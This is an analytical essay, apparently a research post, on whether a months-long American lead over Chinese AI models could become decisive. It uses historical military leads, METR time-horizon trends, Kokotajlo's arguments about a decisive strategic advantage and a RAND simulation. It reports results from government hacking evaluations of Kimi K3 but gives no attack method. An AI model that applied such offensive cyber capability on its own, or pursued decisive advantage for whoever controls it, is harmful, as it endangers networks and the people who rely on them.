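Comparisons of American and Chinese AI models mostly use release dates. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its release, so the American lead may be longer than the gap between release dates, although Chinese companies may also delay releasing their models.

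### How Chinese companies keep up

In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) attribute much of China's AI progress to its own chips, researchers and data. They trace the rest to the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased environments for training models, espionage, researchers who return home, and the use of American models in Chinese research. They think distillation deserves the most attention because it may matter a great deal and is comparatively easy to fix.

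Chips are the main American advantage. Sullivan said that China makes only about 4 per cent as many as Nvidia, the leading American designer, but that smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad raise its effective share to nearly 40 per cent. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China. If Sullivan's 40 per cent is a share of the American amount, the United States has only about two and a half times as much.

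The gap in computing can be wider between individual companies. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Chinese models are only months behind, which suggests that copying, skill or both make up for much of the difference.

### What six months is worth

The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. If a rival follows the same path six months behind, the leader's time horizon is longer by a factor of:

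*2^(6 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.2*

With a lead of four months the factor would be 2.2, and with nine months 5.7.

The doubling time seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, which would put the growth factor for six months between 2.9 and 3.6. The time horizons could be wrong by much more, but an error that affected both countries' models equally would cancel out of the comparison.

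The factor of 3.2 does not mean that the leader is 3.2 times as powerful, because METR's trend mostly describes software tasks with answers that a computer can check. Models are weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Planning a campaign or judging an enemy's intentions is closer to that kind of work than to programming.

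A longer time horizon may also make no difference to one military task and a huge difference to another. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes hacking tests that British and American government evaluators ran on Kimi K3 in July 2026. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best publicly released American models completed it in six and seven.

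On a single attempt, the American models were six or seven times as likely to succeed as Kimi K3. If an attacker could make ten attempts unnoticed, each with the same chance of success, Kimi K3 would have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and the American models almost certainly would. Their advantage would shrink to about one and a half times. A defender who locked the attacker out after the first failure would restore the original advantage, but the simulated network had no active defenders.

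In another test, the models had to turn known flaws in a web browser into working attacks. The most capable models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 might have kept failing even with more attempts, so no single multiple describes the gap between the two sides, even within hacking.

Military power also depends on quantity and organisation. A country with more chips can run more copies of its model, and one that has integrated AI into its forces can make better use of a slightly worse model, as Britain did with its cruder radar.

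### The case that months could be decisive

People who think a lead of months could be decisive expect progress to accelerate. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's version of the argument, AI systems take over AI research. If they compressed ten years of progress into one, a six-month lead would equal five years at the old pace. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in early 2025 that a temporary lead could become lasting because AI will help build better AI.

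In *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (2026), Anthropic urged the United States and its allies not to waste their advantage in chips. According to The Decoder, the paper cites a forecast that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will have 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. If that is right, the main American advantage is growing, and firmer export controls could turn a lead of months into a longer one. But Anthropic would gain from limits on its Chinese competitors. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the newsletter ChinAI, likens the company's position to religious dogma and accuses it of ignoring contrary evidence.

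Even a lead equivalent to five years of progress might not be decisive. Neither Britain's estimated five-year lead in jet engines nor the four-year American atomic monopoly decided the lasting balance of power. Aschenbrenner's supporters could answer that a general acceleration would put the leader ahead in every technology. But new weapons would still require building factories, running tests and training crews, which would probably not speed up as much as research.

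### The case against

Some critics object that racing makes the lead worth less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for example, think a rival could always catch up by theft. Sullivan supports staying ahead but has warned of a "race to the bottom", in which each country skips safety measures because it fears the other. If the makers of a military technology do not fully control it, the country in the lead might be the first to suffer from the haste, as de Havilland was the first to discover the flaws in jet airliners.

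Others object to the comparison with nuclear weapons. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such analogies are misdirecting policy. She accepts that both technologies give a few people enormous responsibility, but quotes two experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a powerful AI model.

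Unlike the Manhattan Project, which did not sell bombs, AI companies sell access to their models. This makes distillation possible, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's outputs, and so can affect how long a lead lasts. In an interview for *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026), Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, calls the gap "narrow and fragile".

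tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that for anyone who wants American companies to slow down, the present gap is the wrong thing to measure. They ask what the gap would be after a slowdown. If Chinese companies get half of their progress from American models and chips, and that half falls in proportion, a slowdown that halved American progress would cut Chinese progress by a quarter. China would catch up, but more slowly than if all its progress were homegrown. Nobody knows the true share.

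### Kokotajlo's thirty years

The most direct attempt to apply historical leads to AI is a 2019 post by Kokotajlo, who later found a serious mistake in it. The post borrows the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about nine games in ten. Kokotajlo thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have rated at least 400 points above the whole world of 30 years earlier. He thought, for example, that the Germany of 1939 could probably have conquered the world of 1910.

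Kokotajlo then supposed that AI would change the world like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. A lead of between three years and about four months would then be equivalent to a 30-year lead at the Industrial Revolution's pace. Companies sometimes get that far ahead, so Kokotajlo put the chance of a single project gaining a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more.

It is doubtful that history shows a large technological lead to be decisive. If later German tanks and aircraft had been sent back to 1910, they would soon have run out of fuel, because the world did not yet produce enough of it. When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, its weapons were at least a decade or two ahead of the Taliban's, yet the Taliban later regained power. More advanced technology is less useful without the industry that supports it, or when the war is about who governs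 afterwards.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo pointed out that the argument had also confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose one project has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 50 a year, so it needs two years to catch up. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the rival finds 500 ideas a year and catches up in about ten weeks. To stay two years ahead, the leader would need a lead of 1,000 ideas.

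Kokotajlo compares two competing AI projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks a great deal.

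Faster progress reduces the lead a project needs, but it also makes any given lead harder to keep. Kokotajlo concluded that holding a three-year lead through a period of faster progress would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century. A project that did a large share of all the research could still keep its lead, because less of its progress would come from research done by others. Kokotajlo guessed that 30 per cent of the strategically important research might be enough.

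Paul Christiano, whose forecast Kokotajlo had used, agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. A company that keeps its inventions to itself earns less from them and so can buy fewer chips.

### When a lead grows

These arguments come down to a race between self-reinforcement and diffusion. Measure the lead in doublings, so that a side with twice its rival's capability is one doubling ahead. In the simplest model:

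*yearly change in lead = (s − d) × lead*

*lead after t years = starting lead × e^((s − d) × t)*

Here *s* is the rate at which a lead builds on itself, for example because better AI models lead to better research, and *d* is the rate at which diffusion erodes it. The lead grows without limit if *s* is larger than *d* and fades if *s* is smaller.

At METR's pace, a six-month lead is about 1.7 doublings, which makes the leader's time horizon 3.2 times its rival's. If *s* exceeds *d* by 0.3, the lead grows to 3 doublings in two years, and the ratio rises to about eight. If *d* exceeds *s* by 0.3, the ratio falls to 1.9 over the same period. A fairly small change in either rate therefore leads to a very different outcome.

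If the two rates are equal, the lead stays at 1.7 doublings. But if both sides then progressed twice as fast, the rival would need three months instead of six to make those 1.7 doublings. This illustrates Kokotajlo's point that a lead can get shorter in time while the gap in capability stays the same.

Nobody has measured *s* or *d*. The best evidence on self-reinforcement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Newsroom America summarises its finding as a possible twofold acceleration of progress at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR stresses that much of it can plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

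Even a confirmed twofold acceleration would not give *s* directly, because a model on public sale also speeds up research in China and so adds little to the lead. The advantage that matters comes from models and methods that a company's rivals cannot use. Anthropic seems to think the methods are valuable, since it described its redactions as removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

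The record of the gap between American and Chinese models also does little to show whether the American lead will last. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the trend lines never cross on Epoch AI's index, but on an index that gives more weight to agents and coding, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027. Even a constant gap would not prove that the two rates are equal, because the United States also spends more on chips, which could sustain a lead that would otherwise fade.

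### RAND's 4,000 simulations

A February 2026 RAND study simulates a more elaborate version of the same race, in which a leader and a follower each have AI capabilities, an economy that uses them, and a stock of computing hardware. The study ran the simulation with 4,000 combinations of assumptions and looked for runs in which the leader's income from AI reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still widening.

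Between 40 and 60 per cent of the runs reached the threshold, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly each side could adjust its investment. In 96 per cent of those, better AI sped up the development of AI. Another 82 runs reached the threshold without this effect, nearly always because the leader spent its extra income on more hardware. That could happen even when the technology spread fairly freely.

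The median time to a hundredfold gap was about ten years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it, although the fastest runs took three years. A six-month lead would therefore have to keep compounding for years before it became decisive.

The follower also had time to respond, but acting early worked much better than acting late. One strategy was to slow the leader's research and restrict its access to what it needed to expand. When the follower waited until the income gap was fivefold, this strategy still prevented a decisive outcome in over 90 per cent of the runs driven by hardware, but in only 12 per cent of those driven by self-improving AI. A real follower might not know whether hardware or self-improving AI was driving the leader's growth.

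The 40 to 60 per cent is the share of the combinations of assumptions that the author tried, not a probability, and different ranges of assumptions would have changed it. The model has no third countries or alliances, and it tracks income rather than military power. The two can differ, as when the Soviet Union matched the United States in nuclear weapons with a much smaller economy.

The threshold is extreme. If the two incomes started equal, the leader's would have to grow about 58 per cent a year faster than the follower's for ten years to reach it. China's economy grew about 31-fold between 1991 and 2017, an average of roughly 14 per cent a year. A new industry can grow much faster than a whole economy, but the simulation describes a world very different from any in the historical record.

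### Stolen designs and stolen weights

The Soviet Union could not use the stolen bomb design until it had made plutonium, whereas running stolen model weights requires only chips, and China already has many. But Wang estimates that the United States could run about seven copies of a stolen model for every Chinese copy, so the theft would immediately give China a model of equal quality but not as many copies. A few copies might be enough for some purposes, such as finding a single flaw in a power station's software, but the shortage would hinder research that uses thousands of copies at once.

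A stolen model also goes out of date, so theft shortens a lead only if it is quicker than the rival's own research. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months and a rival steals each one two months later. The rival then has the latest model half of the time and the one before it the other half. If each theft takes six months, the rival is always one or two models behind. Stealing would then help the rival very little, since Chinese companies can build their own models about six months behind the developer.

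Bomb designs aged much more slowly. A copy of the 1945 bomb could still destroy a city in 1949, even though the Americans had better bombs by then. The same is true of some uses of AI. A model that can help design a dangerous virus will still be able to do so after the next model comes out. Hacking is different because defenders with a newer model may already have found and fixed the flaws that a stolen older model could exploit.

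Stolen weights can also help a thief's own research. A developer who has the model itself, rather than just its answers, can study how it works, train it further and use it to teach a successor. How much that helps depends on the thief's skill. East German industries gained most from espionage where they were already technologically close to the West, and Chinese AI companies are closer to the American frontier than most East German industries ever were to the Western one.

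### Does complexity protect AI leads?

Gilli and Gilli argue that modern weapons have become too complex to copy quickly. Advanced AI models are also complex, and their developers have plenty of unwritten knowledge about how to train them. But the gap in AI is five to ten months, compared with 12 years between the American F-22 stealth fighter and the Chinese J-20.

One reason is that AI researchers can learn a great deal from outside. They can read published papers, examine openly released models and query a competitor's product, whereas outsiders could not try out an F-22. An AI developer can also test an idea in days, while an aircraft manufacturer may wait years for the next prototype. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with openly published weights had been only four months behind the best private ones.

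In AI, complexity protects a lead in chips much better than a lead in models. Making the most advanced chips takes machines and experience that China has not managed to copy, which is why American export controls can work at all. If Huawei's share really falls to 2 per cent, China is losing ground in chips while it keeps pace in models.

A shortage of chips may eventually affect the models too. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* suggests that Kimi K3 needs to be larger, and to do more work per answer, to match American models. But the evidence on cost is mixed. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than an American model of similar ability on five of seven tests.

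### How long an AI lead is usable

Suppose China needs nine months to match a new American model. The United States can use its lead only for the part of those nine months that remains once the model is in service. The fielding times below are invented, but their order is realistic.

| Use of the model | Months to field | Usable months |
|---|---|---|
| Research inside the company that built it | 0 | 9 |
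| Hacking by an intelligence agency | 1 | 8 |
| Analysing intelligence reports | 6 | 3 |
| Software for military headquarters | 24 | none |

The eight-month figure for hacking is an upper limit, because a defender who notices an attack may need only weeks to repair the flaw. An agency would therefore have to choose between using the advantage and keeping it secret, as the Allies did with their decrypts.

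The table understates the prospects for the slow uses because it assumes that the holder starts again with each model. An army might instead spend two years building a system that can accept any model, then replace the model every few months. From then on, its system would always be some months ahead of the enemy's. Britain did something similar when it built its air-defence network before the war and later added better radars. A series of short leads can be worth as much as one long one, as McCue argued about the Bay of Biscay, provided the organisation is ready to use each of them.

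A short lead in AI could produce a longer lead in another technology. If a model helps the leader design a new weapon, a rival may match the model within nine months and still need years to copy the weapon or find a countermeasure. However, the leader would also need years to build the weapon.

### Which historical conditions apply

The past cases suggest that several conditions helped short leads matter. The table compares these conditions with the position of the United States in late 2026.

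| Condition | Example | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The holder could use the lead at once | British radar in 1940 | Holds for research and hacking, fails for most weapons |
| The rival lacked something essential | Soviet plutonium | Holds in part: China has fewer chips, but not too few to compete |
| The rival misunderstood what the holder had | Ten-centimetre radar, Ultra | Fails for released models, unknown for unreleased ones |
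| The rival had no cheap counter | The V-2 | Unknown, and probably different for each use |
| The contest was close enough for a small advantage to matter | The Battle of Britain | Unknown until there is a contest |
| The lead produced something that outlasted it | The R-7 as a space rocket | Unknown: depends on self-reinforcement |

The clearest difference from the past is that AI developers reveal what their models can do when they release them. The Germans puzzled for months over the ten-centimetre radar, but Chinese developers can try a new American model the day it goes on sale and see exactly what they have to match. Only a model that a company or government kept to itself could come as a surprise, and its owner would give up the income and wide use that a release brings.

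The uncertainty about self-reinforcement is more important. No jet engine, missile or cipher machine did much to help its owner invent the next one, so the historical cases provide almost no evidence about *s*, though they provide much more about *d*. Determined rivals with good engineers usually closed a gap faster than the leader expected, and China has many good engineers.
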